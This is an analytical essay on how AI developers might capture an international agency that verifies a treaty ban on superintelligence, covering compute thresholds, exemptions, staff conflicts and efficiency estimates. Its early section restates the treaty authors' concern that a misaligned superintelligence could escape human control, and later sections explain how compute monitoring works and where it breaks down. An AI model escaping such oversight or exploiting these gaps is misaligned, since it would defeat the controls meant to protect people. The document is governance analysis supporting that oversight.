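# Industry capture of an international AI verification agency: expertise, staff movement and safeguards

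## The proposed agency and the decisions open to influence

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means a hypothetical AI system substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Many AI companies openly aim to build it. Some researchers and campaign groups want governments to ban it by treaty until someone can show how to build it safely, and in late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for such a ban. A treaty of that kind needs an agency to decide how much training is too much, keep track of the hardware and help send inspectors, and no such agency exists.

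In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, drafted a fifteen-article treaty that would create an international AI verification agency. They offer the text as an illustration for governments to negotiate over, and they say many of its numbers are guesses.

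Their case for a halt rests mainly on misalignment, the danger that an AI system pursues goals its makers never intended. A modern system's behaviour depends on hundreds of billions of numbers, called weights, which are set by an automated process rather than by engineers. Nobody can tell from the weights how the system will act in a situation unlike its training. Scher and colleagues expect that a superintelligence made this way could permanently escape human control and plausibly kill everyone. Experts disagree widely about how likely that is. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome if AI came to outperform humans at everything. Scher and colleagues think a 10% chance is enough to justify stopping, possibly for decades.

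A promise to stop would achieve little on its own. If the United States paused alone, they estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries promised to pause, each would suspect the other of hiding chips. Most of the draft therefore concerns how each side can verify that the other is keeping its word.

### Compute, chips and thresholds

Training a model means feeding it data and adjusting its weights, over and over. The work comes down to an enormous number of additions and multiplications. Their total is the run's training compute, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. (FLOP per second is a different thing: the speed of a chip.)

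Scher and colleagues base their limits on this count. They ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need prior approval, and the agency may monitor them. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval. They also ban using more than 10^23 FLOP to retrain a model that predates the treaty, because the weights of many such models are already public and inspectors could not recall them.

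The draft's reference chip is the H100, a processor from the American company NVIDIA. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At realistic efficiency, they would perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years. A data centre with 100,000 of them would cross the 10^24 threshold in under three hours.

The ban is severe by the standards of 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier that year, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) counts about 30 that had passed 10^25, the first of which was GPT-4. Scher and colleagues set the figure low deliberately. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they use compute as a proxy. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* bases the figures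 on the same uncertainty about how much compute a dangerous model needs. The approach also has support outside MIRI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals made since 2023, recommends a treaty with its own compute threshold.

Somebody has to choose the compute threshold in a treaty and keep revising it, because better algorithms get more capability from the same compute each year. The threshold therefore depends on judgment, although much of its appeal is that it looks like a mechanical rule.

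Checking the limits, if it is possible, depends on the hardware. Large-scale training needs thousands of AI chips, processors specialised for this kind of arithmetic, and few firms can make them. NVIDIA designs most of them, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates most of the advanced ones, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML sells. Under the draft, any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips must be in a declared facility open to monitoring. Owners keep their chips and may still run existing models for customers.

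The AI industry would survive this halt. Developers would still have data centres, revenue and staff, and a strong commercial interest in where the agency sets its limits.

### Who decides

Scher and colleagues divide power between an Executive Council and the agency itself, which their draft calls the Coalition Technical Body. The Council initially consists of the United States and China, and others can join later. It sets policy, adopts the budget and appoints the Director-General, who runs the agency for a four-year term, renewable once. The Council can also recall the Director-General. It acts only by consensus, and either government can veto any agency decision. The agency's technical staff work in divisions that cover areas such as chip tracking, chip-use verification and research controls.

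If delay would be a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change a FLOP threshold, the cluster size that requires monitoring, or the boundary of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

The treaty text is unclear about how ordinary changes are made. One article has the agency propose new thresholds, and the accompanying commentary describes the treaty as resistant to short-term pressure because loosening it takes consensus. Other articles let the agency make changes itself, subject to veto, and MIRI describes the process that way too. A new threshold would need approval from two governments under the first reading, but under the second it would stand until one of them vetoed it. The second would be better for a company that wants a threshold raised, because the company would only have to persuade the agency's experts without alarming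 officials in Washington or Beijing.

Tightening the threshold is easy to block on both readings. The veto that protects each state from the other also lets a developer stop a lower threshold by winning over either government. That government can stop an emergency change just by withholding approval for a month.

Council members would fund the agency's regular budget through assessed contributions, in shares the Council itself sets, so two governments would cover all of it at the start. Developers would pay no fees, so the agency's payroll would not depend on the firms it monitors. The draft neither allows nor prohibits gifts, borrowed equipment or staff on loan from companies.

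MIRI's earlier draft spread power more widely. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes a Council of fifteen seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states. Most Council votes need a simple majority, and all parties contribute funding. Under these rules, a developer with the support of only one government could block few decisions. The drawbacks are that the body would be slower and that neither superpower could be sure of stopping a decision it considered dangerous. Scher and colleagues evidently judged that the two would not join on such terms.

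### The decisions that need technical judgement

Besides thresholds, the draft relies heavily on two instruments for daily regulation. The first is the AI Technique Whitelist, the agency's list of permitted methods, such as network designs, algorithms that adjust the weights, and ways of splitting work across chips. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only listed methods. The list is meant to freeze training methods as well as limit the amount of compute, and an unlisted technique in a training run would be evidence that someone has done forbidden research. The second instrument is the carve-out, which lets a named kind of work exceed a threshold or receive a presumption of approval. Scher and colleagues mention carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and would allow them for anything else the Director-General deems safe.

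The table sets out the main decisions in their draft that no formula can settle.

| Decision | What someone has to judge | Check by the two governments |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a FLOP threshold | How much compute now yields a dangerous model | Veto or consensus, depending on the reading; 30-day limit on emergency changes |
| Listing a technique | Whether a method is safe, and whether a variant of it is a new method | Either can veto |
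| Approving a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Whether code and data match the declaration, and which mid-run changes are minor | An inspector from each country must approve |
| Pausing a run | Whether the model's capabilities or behaviour are "worrisome" | Either can veto |
| Granting a carve-out | Whether the activity is safe at that scale | Either can veto |
| Classing research as controlled or prohibited | How far the work would advance general AI | Either can veto |
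| Choosing verification methods for a data centre | Which cameras, power readings or chip mechanisms can tell training from ordinary use | Either can veto |
| Testing new models | Which tests to run, and what the results imply for the thresholds | Either can veto |
| Launching a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site | Whether the evidence of hidden activity is credible | Both must approve |

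Carve-outs look like the decision most open to influence. They can make training above 10^24 FLOP lawful, and no government has to vote for them as long as neither objects. The If Anyone Builds It draft required a two-thirds vote of the Council for the same step. The exempt categories can also be stretched. A medical model that reads scans is narrow, but one that reads the whole research literature and plans experiments is close to a general-purpose system. A company seeking an exemption would naturally describe its project as the narrow kind, so the agency would need staff who could tell the difference.

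Research controls raise a similar difficulty. Research may be "controlled", meaning it can go ahead under monitoring, or "prohibited" altogether. The preliminary text restricted any improvement to the methods behind frontier models. Scher and colleagues narrowed this to work that would "significantly" increase capability towards superintelligence or "dramatically" cut the compute needed, alongside restrictions on chip research and on training methods that evade monitoring. The narrower wording spares a lot of harmless science, but someone must decide what "significantly" and "dramatically" mean. That falls to a division with a representative from each party to the treaty, which may redraw the boundary in response to requests from researchers or organisations. A developer could therefore openly petition for a change, and some petitions would deserve to succeed.

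The whitelist has a less obvious version of the problem. Engineers modify training algorithms all the time, and the inventor of a modification can usually judge better than an inspector whether it amounts to a new technique. The inventor will often work for the company that wants to use it.

Two features of the draft make capture harder. The agency must pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to the United States and China, and both countries run their own verification efforts with their intelligence services. A secret bargain between the agency and a single American developer would have to survive Chinese scrutiny, which seems a stronger safeguard than most domestic regulators face. But this safeguard depends on the rivalry between the two states, and it stops working where their industries want the same thing. If developers in both countries wanted a generous exemption for medical models,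 for example, neither government would have an obvious reason to object.

Outsiders would have trouble noticing industry influence on the thresholds. The agency's tests of new models inform the thresholds, but MIRI explains that the details of these tests stay secret by default. The Director-General releases them only if that may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. There are good reasons to keep information about dangerous capabilities secret, but it means an independent scientist could seldom check whether a threshold follows from the evidence behind it.

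### National regulators and licences

*A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, starts from national law. Its first phase aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, with independent regulators in each country enforcing the rules under a treaty. ControlAI would turn the existing national AI safety institutes, government bodies that study advanced models, into those regulators. The second phase would add international institutions to hold the arrangement together.

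ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a policy brief for the United States, proposes a licensing agency led by commissioners whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms. Developers would need a licence to train a model above 10^25 FLOP, ten times the level at which the MIRI draft bans training. Data centres would need a separate licence above 10^17 FLOP per second, roughly the speed of a hundred H100s, and firms building applications on a licensed model would need a third type. The proposal would ban certain capabilities at any scale, including superintelligence and the ability to improve other AI systems.

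Licensing puts the regulator in much closer contact with developers than a ban does. Applicants submit their own plans for managing risk, and officials decide case by case whether the plans are good enough. Under ControlAI's proposal, an AI Security Board of experts would define the thresholds after consulting industry and the defence and intelligence agencies, and a separate advisory group would be drawn from leading universities. ControlAI also suggests that fees from regulated companies could fund the regulator, as they do at the US Food and Drug Administration, to "align incentives" and speed up decisions. The MIRI draft avoids dependence on company fees, but it is vulnerable because only a small number of people have to agree. ControlAI's scheme would involve more officials and more negotiations in every country that joined.

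### Rules for the agency's own staff

Scher and colleagues include no rule on conflicts of interest in the fifteen articles or the appendices, so an inspector could own shares in a frontier developer. A division head could approve a carve-out for a former employer, or negotiate a job with a company while classifying its research and leave for that job the next day. The If Anyone Builds It draft has the same gap. Both texts leave much to annexes that nobody has written yet, so the omission may mean only that the subject had not come up.

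The rules that do apply to staff have other purposes. The agency must protect commercial and state secrets, and inspectors may not carry data or storage devices out of a training facility. Whistleblower protection extends to public officials and contractors who report treaty violations or activities that pose a serious risk of extinction. It might not cover someone who reports an exemption that a compromised official granted through the proper procedure.

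The gap would matter less if the agency could hire from a large pool of people with no ties to the industry. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, and they quote the head of an Amazon research lab who would trust fewer than 150 people with the budget to develop a frontier model. They use these figures to argue that states could monitor a large share of the people able to do forbidden research. To that end, the draft allows the agency's research division to track where former AI researchers work. This tracking is meant to catch secret projects, and the draft does not apply it to people who leave the agency to work for a developer.

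## What counts as industry capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry causes a lasting shift in its regulator's decisions, away from the regulator's public purpose and towards the industry's interest. An official who leaves a developer, joins the agency and approves an exemption for the old employer might be an example. But the official might instead have been right about the exemption, been careless, or followed a government's orders. People loosely call all of these capture, although each needs a different safeguard.

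### From Stigler to a stricter test

The American economist George Stigler gave the best-known account of industry capture in 1971. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) quotes his central claim that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Stigler was thinking of firms that use the state to keep competitors out. A compulsory licence for a trade, for instance, protects everyone who already holds one. These few licence holders gain enough to work hard to keep the rule, while its cost is spread across customers who hardly notice.

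Stigler also proposed detecting capture by looking at who gains and who loses from a policy, and inferring from that what its makers intended. But as the economist Roger Noll pointed out, almost any regulation moves money around, so a search for winners will always find some.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think this low standard of proof has misled scholars for decades. Their example is an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the law that created the new railroad commission. Olney expected the commission to eventually take the "business and railroad view of things". Writers have since quoted the letter as proof that the railroads captured the commission, but it shows only that one lawyer with a stake in the outcome predicted they would.

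Carpenter and Moss ask for three things before anyone calls a regulator captured:

1. A defeasible account of the public interest, meaning one stated clearly enough that evidence or argument could show it to be wrong.
2. A shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Action by the industry, taken with the intent of producing the shift, and effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

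A motive is not enough to show capture, and neither is a benefit, since a rule can help an industry by luck or as a by-product of serving the public. Carpenter and Moss accept that their test will miss some real cases, but they consider false accusations the more common error currently.

Few historical cases pass this test. The closest that Moss and Carpenter can find, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, is the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to air routes until its abolition, and even there they consider the third element hard to prove. Another supposed classic is the Federal Radio Commission's 1927 decision not to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting. Later writers attributed it to existing stations that wanted no competitors, but listeners and radio manufacturers had wanted the same decision, and Moss and Carpenter report that a re-examination found essentially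 no evidence of capture.

The first element would be easier to establish for a treaty agency than for most regulators. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests inferring the public interest from the statutes a legislature has passed, and a treaty could be used in the same way. The purpose of the MIRI draft is to stop anyone building superintelligence before it can be done safely, which is much narrower than, for example, regulating the airwaves for everyone's benefit. People could still disagree about whether a threshold of 10^24 FLOP serves that purpose better than one three times as high. The second element would be harder for an outsider to show because of the secrecy around the agency's tests.

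The requirement of intent is the most debatable part of the definition. James Kwak, a legal scholar, describes "cultural capture", in which officials absorb an industry's assumptions and come to believe sincerely that what helps the industry helps the public. An agency staffed largely by former AI developers might think this way even if no company planned it. Carpenter and Moss would call that capture only if firms had set out to shape the officials' outlook for private gain. That seems a fair rule for accusations, but it is too strict for designing an agency, because a threshold that is too high is equally dangerous whether or not anyone intended to raise it. For example, banning inspectors from owning shares in developers does not require proof that a developer has ever exploited such a holding.

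### Weak and strong capture

Capture also varies in strength. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when industry influence makes a regulation worse but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Strong capture leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation, or with a completely new policy and agency.

Moss and Carpenter express this as a calculation. Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its costs, C the loss that capture causes, and η the smallest net benefit that makes the regulation worth having. Capture is weak if B − K − C is at least η, and strong if it is less. If a rule has benefits of 100 and costs of 30, and any positive net benefit makes it worth having, capture can cause a loss of up to 70 before the public would be better off without the rule.

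Moss and Carpenter suspect that weak capture is nearly everywhere and strong capture is rare. Their evidence comes mostly from American agencies that make many decisions, such as whether to approve a drug or cite a mine, where a single bad decision does limited harm. The same pattern may not hold for an agency meant to prevent superintelligence. If Scher and colleagues are right about the danger, one exempted training run could cancel the entire benefit of the treaty. Moss and Carpenter accept that, in principle, influence can affect very little of a regulator's work and still do more harm than the regulator does good. For example, an agency could run its chip register honestly and inspect every declared data centre, but still fail because of one standing exemption.

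The distinction also affects the choice of remedy. Dickinson treats the risk of capture as one reason to pass fewer laws about particular technologies and to rely on courts applying general principles such as liability for harm. Carpenter and Moss object to treating capture as automatic grounds for deregulation, since a weakly captured regulation is still worth keeping. Where a regulator has become far too lenient, abolishing the rules would remove the remaining limits on the industry, and a new agency may be better. The US Interior Department replaced its offshore oil regulator, the Minerals Management Service, after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010. Governments could also replace a treaty agency, but they would have to negotiate the new one while the old one was still failing.

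### Other explanations for a bad decision

Suppose the agency grants an exemption for medical models, and two years later developers are using the exemption to train general-purpose systems. This could have happened in several ways.

Bribery can be a means of capture, but a developer paying an official for a single approval is ordinary corruption. Bribery becomes capture when it repeatedly sways the agency's decisions. Moss and Carpenter expect explicit purchases to be unusual in the United States, and think unspoken exchanges through campaign donations or later employment are far more typical.

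Lobbying is an attempt to influence, and many attempts fail. A developer that argues for a medical carve-out and loses has captured nobody.

The agency may also have agreed with the developers on good evidence and been unlucky. The political scientist Nolan McCarty has modelled regulation in fields so complex that officials need specialised information from business. Policy in such fields can favour industry even when the regulator is honestly pursuing the public interest, and the result may still be better than either a ban or no regulation. From outside, this looks much like capture. The most useful evidence would be whether the agency checked the developers' claims against information from other sources, and whether it ever turned the developers down.

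Industry capture is different from incompetence and deception. Even without industry influence, an inspector may fail to see that a model described as a medical tool can also write software. If the developer concealed that ability, it deceived the agency, which is serious but isn't capture. An agency that discovers it was deceived will usually change its procedures, while a captured one tends to find reasons not to.

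The last possibility is that a government told the agency what to do. Moss and Carpenter describe research on US mine safety in which political appointees measurably changed how inspectors enforced the rules, beyond any influence from mining companies. They make a related point about the Minerals Management Service, which observers often cite as a model of capture. Mining and oil companies pressed their regulators, but elected politicians had also given the Service potentially incompatible aims, and voters favoured the industry.

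### The US testing centre and the White House

The American government's centre for testing AI shows how hard it can be to separate political control from capture. The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is a division of the Commerce Department. According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November 2026, the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The report relied on two anonymous former officials. The centre had also stopped publishing its findings on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August Congress began asking why.

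It is a small body for so much responsibility. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and it has no permanent director.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the technology industry. Others thought closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about it.

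The reports stopped, which is a visible change. The administration is also known to prefer leaving companies to police themselves. In September, President Trump asked the leading developers for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. But there is no evidence that a company asked for the new reporting line or for the reports to stop. OpenAI, the only developer whose lobbying appears in the story, had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. On this evidence, the episode is political control rather than industry capture. Emails from a company asking the White House to hold back a damaging test result would change that judgement.

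The arrangement does make capture easier, though. A developer that dislikes a finding could go to a political office that has many other reasons to keep the company happy, rather than having to persuade a group of technical staff.

### Looser rules, or tighter rules for rivals

In Stigler's account, firms wanted more regulation because it kept competitors out. Carpenter and Moss think that in recent decades industry has more often wanted less regulation. They call the result corrosive capture, in which rules or enforcement become weaker than lawmakers intended or the public interest requires. Either kind of capture could happen to an AI verification agency.

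The draft treaty would shelter established companies. Developers could keep selling access to the large models they already have, while a newcomer could not lawfully train one to match them. By Carpenter and Moss's test, this benefit alone does not prove capture, because a halt on training has to stop newcomers from catching up. A restriction would be suspicious if it hurt rivals without adding safety. For example, a company that sells access to its own models would gain if the agency tightened the limit on retraining free ones, and it could present its request for the change as a safety measure.

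In *AI safety and regulatory capture*, Metcalf (2025) takes this danger more seriously than most people who favour safety rules do. Metcalf defines capture as the use of economic or political power to turn regulation into unjust enrichment, and argues that AI safety has enormous potential for it. Researchers, politicians and the public all support safety regulation, but few authors have examined in detail what a captured version would do. Metcalf sets out the harms and injustices it could create and criticises several proposed remedies. The warning is especially relevant to a treaty that bans most frontier training, because the agency would have so much power over who may compete that anyone able to steer it could gain a great deal.

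The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, makes a similar argument using an old theory about bans on selling alcohol. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers quietly supported them because they profited from illegal sales. R Street compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists. The theory explains how sincere campaigners and self-interested firms can end up supporting the same rules. It does not show whether the campaigners are right, since a safety rule can be right even if a company profits from it.

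In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, outlined legislation for frontier developers. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

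Amodei argues that the most advanced AI needs pacing, and the waiting period applies that pacing at the point where one model speeds up the making of its successor. Anthropic had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei does not support a general pause, so the plan would leave Anthropic free to keep competing at the frontier.

Sacks's charge fails the strict test because no government had adopted the plan, so no policy had shifted. It deserves more consideration as a warning about what the plan might become. Assessments and outside tests cost money whatever a company's size, and Anthropic can afford them more easily than a newcomer could. The waiting period counts against the charge, since it would bind whoever had the strongest model. Amodei's rivals Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had backed an earlier call for a slowdown,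 but one would expect that whether they shared a real fear or an interest in keeping others out. Settling the argument requires asking what each provision would add to safety and whom it would burden.

### What interviews and news counts can show

There is little research on capture in AI policy, and the two most detailed studies measure something short of capture. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 policy experts in January and February 2024, for 40 to 60 minutes each. The experts were mainly people in the United States, in government, universities and civil society. The team did not approach anyone who then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each expert a list of ways in which industry might influence policy and asked which mattered most at the time.

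| Channel | What it means | Interviews naming it, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which issues policymakers attend to | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying and other direct participation in policymaking | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence through academics and think tanks | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what policymakers get to know | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Policymakers' deference to people with prestige | 7 |
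| Media capture | Influence through the press | 7 |

The revolving door was also on the list, but fewer experts picked it than the leading channels. Most interviewees did not think that industry had captured US AI policy, although many were uneasy about how much influence it had. They worried mainly that rules would be too weak or that there would be none. One, at a European think tank, described industry efforts to weaken the EU's AI Act by widening an exemption for open-source models and raising the compute threshold that defines an advanced model. The MIRI draft would give the agency control over the same two instruments, exemptions and thresholds.

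The interviews record what well-placed people believed in early 2024, before most of the present arguments about AI policy. The counts measure how many interviews mentioned a channel, not how much the channel affected policy. Interviewees were also shown a list, which prompts people to recognise the items on it. The experts disagreed about what regulation was for. They gave 14 different goals, and only preventing harm was close to universal. Without a shared account of the public interest, nobody could have applied Carpenter and Moss's first test to the answers.

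The larger and more recent study is *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), by a team mainly at Trinity College Dublin, with co-authors at Carnegie Mellon, Delft and Edinburgh. The team listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories and looked for them in 100 news articles. Of these, 25 came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum, and 75 were Reuters stories from the periods around three international AI summits, between October 2023 and March 2025. Two people read each article separately and then settled their disagreements together.

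They found 249 instances, with at least one in all but 11 articles. The most common categories were shaping public debate and evading existing law. The argument that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16% of the articles, more than any other justification.

The total depends heavily on the source of the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the private forum and 3% of those from Reuters, while the revolving door appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. The forum's members had selected articles for being about capture, so the Reuters figures are the better guide to ordinary reporting. Even these figures reflect what a news agency considered worth publishing. Reuters would probably not report a quiet conversation that changed a technical definition, but it could run several stories about a noisy campaign that failed.

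The labels were also hard to apply. Before discussion, the two readers chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had no mechanism in common for 35. Some of the mechanisms would not count as capture under a strict definition. A company can break copyright law even when its regulator is independent, and hyping a product is a sales technique until an official acts on it. Birhane and colleagues state that they did not measure the extent of capture or its causes, yet they urge policymakers to treat it as an emergency. Their evidence does not support that recommendation. Their list is more useful as a guide to where an investigator might start looking.

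### When a government presses the company's case

National regulators deal with companies directly, but the members of a treaty body are governments, which are entitled to argue for their own countries' companies. Given the vetoes in the MIRI draft, an American developer that wanted to keep a high threshold could lobby the US government instead of the agency. The threshold would then stay where it was even if the agency's staff had no conflicts of interest and gave excellent advice.

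Whether this is capture depends on why the government acted. Officials may oppose a lower threshold because a company persuaded them to, or because they independently concluded that the country needs a lead in AI. The definition in Carpenter and Moss covers the capture of lawmakers as well as agencies, so the first case would count. Proving it requires showing that the company changed the government's position and that this position then changed the treaty body's decision. Lobbying disclosures might contain evidence of the company's influence on the government, but evidence of the government's influence on the treaty body would be in the records of confidential talks between two rival powers.

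Something similar has happened at the International Seabed Authority, which was set up under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and controls mining of the ocean floor beyond national waters. A private company can get a contract only if a member state sponsors it. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, works through a subsidiary sponsored by the Pacific island state of Nauru. In 2021 Nauru, formally exercising its rights as a sovereign state, invoked a treaty clause that gave the Authority two years to finish the commercial mining rules the company needed.

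The Authority's own staff have also faced accusations. The New York Times reported in 2022, based on internal documents, that the Authority had given the company's executives data on some of the most valuable seabed sites and later set those sites aside for the company's use. The treaty reserves such areas for the benefit of developing countries. The Authority denied mishandling the data. The following year, a German minister accused the Authority's secretary-general, Michael Lodge, of abandoning neutrality by arguing against governments that wanted to go more slowly. Lodge rejected the accusation.

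The case shows a company's interest reaching the Authority through a member state, but it does not prove capture. Nauru stood to earn money from mining and had its own reasons to hurry. The outcome also went against the company, since the two-year deadline passed in July 2023 without the Authority adopting any mining rules. The Authority has well over a hundred members, and many of them have no mining company to promote. An AI treaty that began with the United States and China would have no such neutral members on its Council, because both countries have frontier AI developers.

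ControlAI's plan would give more of the work to national regulators, which it wants to be independent of political decisions. China could not easily provide that independence, because its regulators answer to a government that the Communist Party directs, and enforcement can tighten or relax with the Party's priorities. Local officials also have an incentive to favour local companies, since investment and growth help their careers. During China's campaign against air pollution in the 2010s, local governments in industrial provinces under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their factories, until the central government sent its own inspection teams. An AI laboratory that brought its province prestige could expect similar protection, perhaps without asking for it. American officials face the same temptation when a data centre brings jobs to their state.

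China's civil nuclear industry suggests a more practical standard, which is whether outside inspectors can take their own measurements. China's nuclear regulator is no more independent of the Party than the country's other regulators, yet China has built up competent technical oversight, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects some of its civilian facilities. Outside inspectors who can measure for themselves depend less on the national regulator's independence. For AI, that would require an agency whose staff could measure a training run without relying on the developer to explain it.

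## Dependence on developers for technical knowledge

Inspectors with access and instruments can measure a training run. To decide how large a run should be legal, the agency also has to know what current methods can do with that much compute, and most people who know this work for the companies that the treaty would restrict. The worry about their position runs as follows:

1. To set a sound threshold, the agency must know how much capability current methods get from a given amount of compute.
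2. Frontier developers hold most of that knowledge.
3. Developers gain from some answers and lose from others.
4. The agency cannot check the answers they give.
5. Its thresholds therefore drift towards the answers that developers prefer.

Capture of this kind does not require bribery, so a rule against gifts or shareholdings would not prevent it. The first four claims in the argument are all partly true, but the conclusion also assumes that the agency keeps trusting a source it knows has a stake in the answer.

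### What the agency has to know

Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, as a precedent for numerical limits on dangerous technology. A 150-kiloton bomb is as destructive now as it was then, but a fixed compute threshold allows more capable AI models each year as algorithms and data improve.

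A strict compute limit can partly make up for an agency's lack of technical knowledge. Scher and colleagues picked 10^24 FLOP because they expect models below it to be safe with 2025 methods, and because it leaves some margin for progress. The agency could defend such a limit without knowing much, though the limit would ban some harmless work. Revising it takes more knowledge, because the agency would need to estimate the efficiency rate, meaning the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls each year.

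Suppose the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year. After three years, a developer needs 27 times less compute, so the agency would have to cut its threshold from 10^24 to about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP to hold capability constant. If developers persuade the agency that the annual factor is only 1.5, it will calculate a three-year reduction of about 3.4 times and set the threshold at 3 × 10^23 FLOP. That is eight times too high, but outsiders would see that the agency had cut its threshold by 70%.

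Scher and colleagues use a rate of 3, from a 2024 analysis of models released between 2012 and 2023. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found about the same figure with a different method, tracking the cost of running open models on standard tests and removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed about 4 in 2025. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares such figures and notes how well they agree.

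Newer estimates disagree much more. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training, the further training that follows a model's main run. It estimates progress at 16× to 60× a year, depending on the averaging method. Even the lower figure is at least five times the estimate in the draft treaty, which MIRI also published. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho, who also led the 2024 analysis, gives a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. The error bars on the published estimates that Ho collected run from 1.1× to 300×. He converts the results of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) to about 2.2× a year for large training runs, near the bottom of that range.

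The table applies some of these rates to a 10^24 threshold. Its last column shows how long 16 H100 chips, the most anyone may run unmonitored under the draft, would take to reach the corrected threshold at the speed Scher and colleagues assume.

| Efficiency rate per year | Threshold that holds capability constant after three years | Time for 16 H100s to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (the developers' claim in the example) | 3.0 × 10^23 FLOP | 7 months |
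| 2.2 (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*) | 9 × 10^22 | 9 weeks |
| 3 (Scher and colleagues) | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days |
| 10 (Epoch AI, best guess) | 10^21 | 18 hours |
| 60 (MIRI, highest figure) | 5 × 10^18 | 5 minutes |

The bottom rows extrapolate three more years from a couple of years of data, often with a handful of models per trend line, so they are not forecasts. But at a rate of 10, the corrected threshold would already be below 10^22 FLOP, where the draft requires no approval. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes how regulators must then keep lowering the threshold until people can train dangerous models on clusters too small to monitor.

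### Why doing nothing favours developers

The draft tries to stop this improvement by banning the research behind it. Scher and colleagues fear sudden jumps as well as steady progress, and cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. If the ban worked perfectly, the efficiency rate would fall to 1 and the threshold could stay the same.

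A few years into the treaty, developers could argue that the ban had worked and that no cut was necessary, and they might be right. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* presents evidence that much of the measured algorithmic progress came from growth in compute. Compute for notable models has grown about fourfold a year, and some innovations improve efficiency far more at large scale. In the paper's experiments, a modern transformer was 6 times as efficient as an older design in small runs and 26 times as efficient in runs thirty times larger. A treaty that froze the size of training runs would remove much of that gain. Ho finds the argument plausible but not decisive, because the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP and the conclusions extend to 10^23. Ho also attributes a large share of the progress to better training data, which developers could keep improving under a cap on compute.

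An honest agency would therefore face a real scientific question, and developers could benefit just by prolonging the debate, because the threshold stays at 10^24 FLOP until someone changes it and either government can block a cut. If the true rate is 3, three years without a decision would leave the threshold 27 times too high, which is worse than the eightfold error from believing the developers. A lawful run could then achieve what took 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP at the start, well above the level that GPT-4 was the first model to exceed.

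Scher and colleagues leave each cut in the threshold to a new decision. Governments could instead write the treaty so that the threshold fell by a fixed factor every year unless Washington and Beijing both voted to hold it. To prevent a cut, the developers would then have to convince both governments that the research ban was working.

Governments that agree on a treaty's purpose can still take years to settle one technical number. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in effect since 1997, requires member states to declare plants that handle more than set amounts of its Schedule 2 chemicals, which are useful for making weapons but also have some commercial uses. Mixtures containing only a low concentration of these chemicals are generally exempt, and the treaty left members to agree on what "low" meant.

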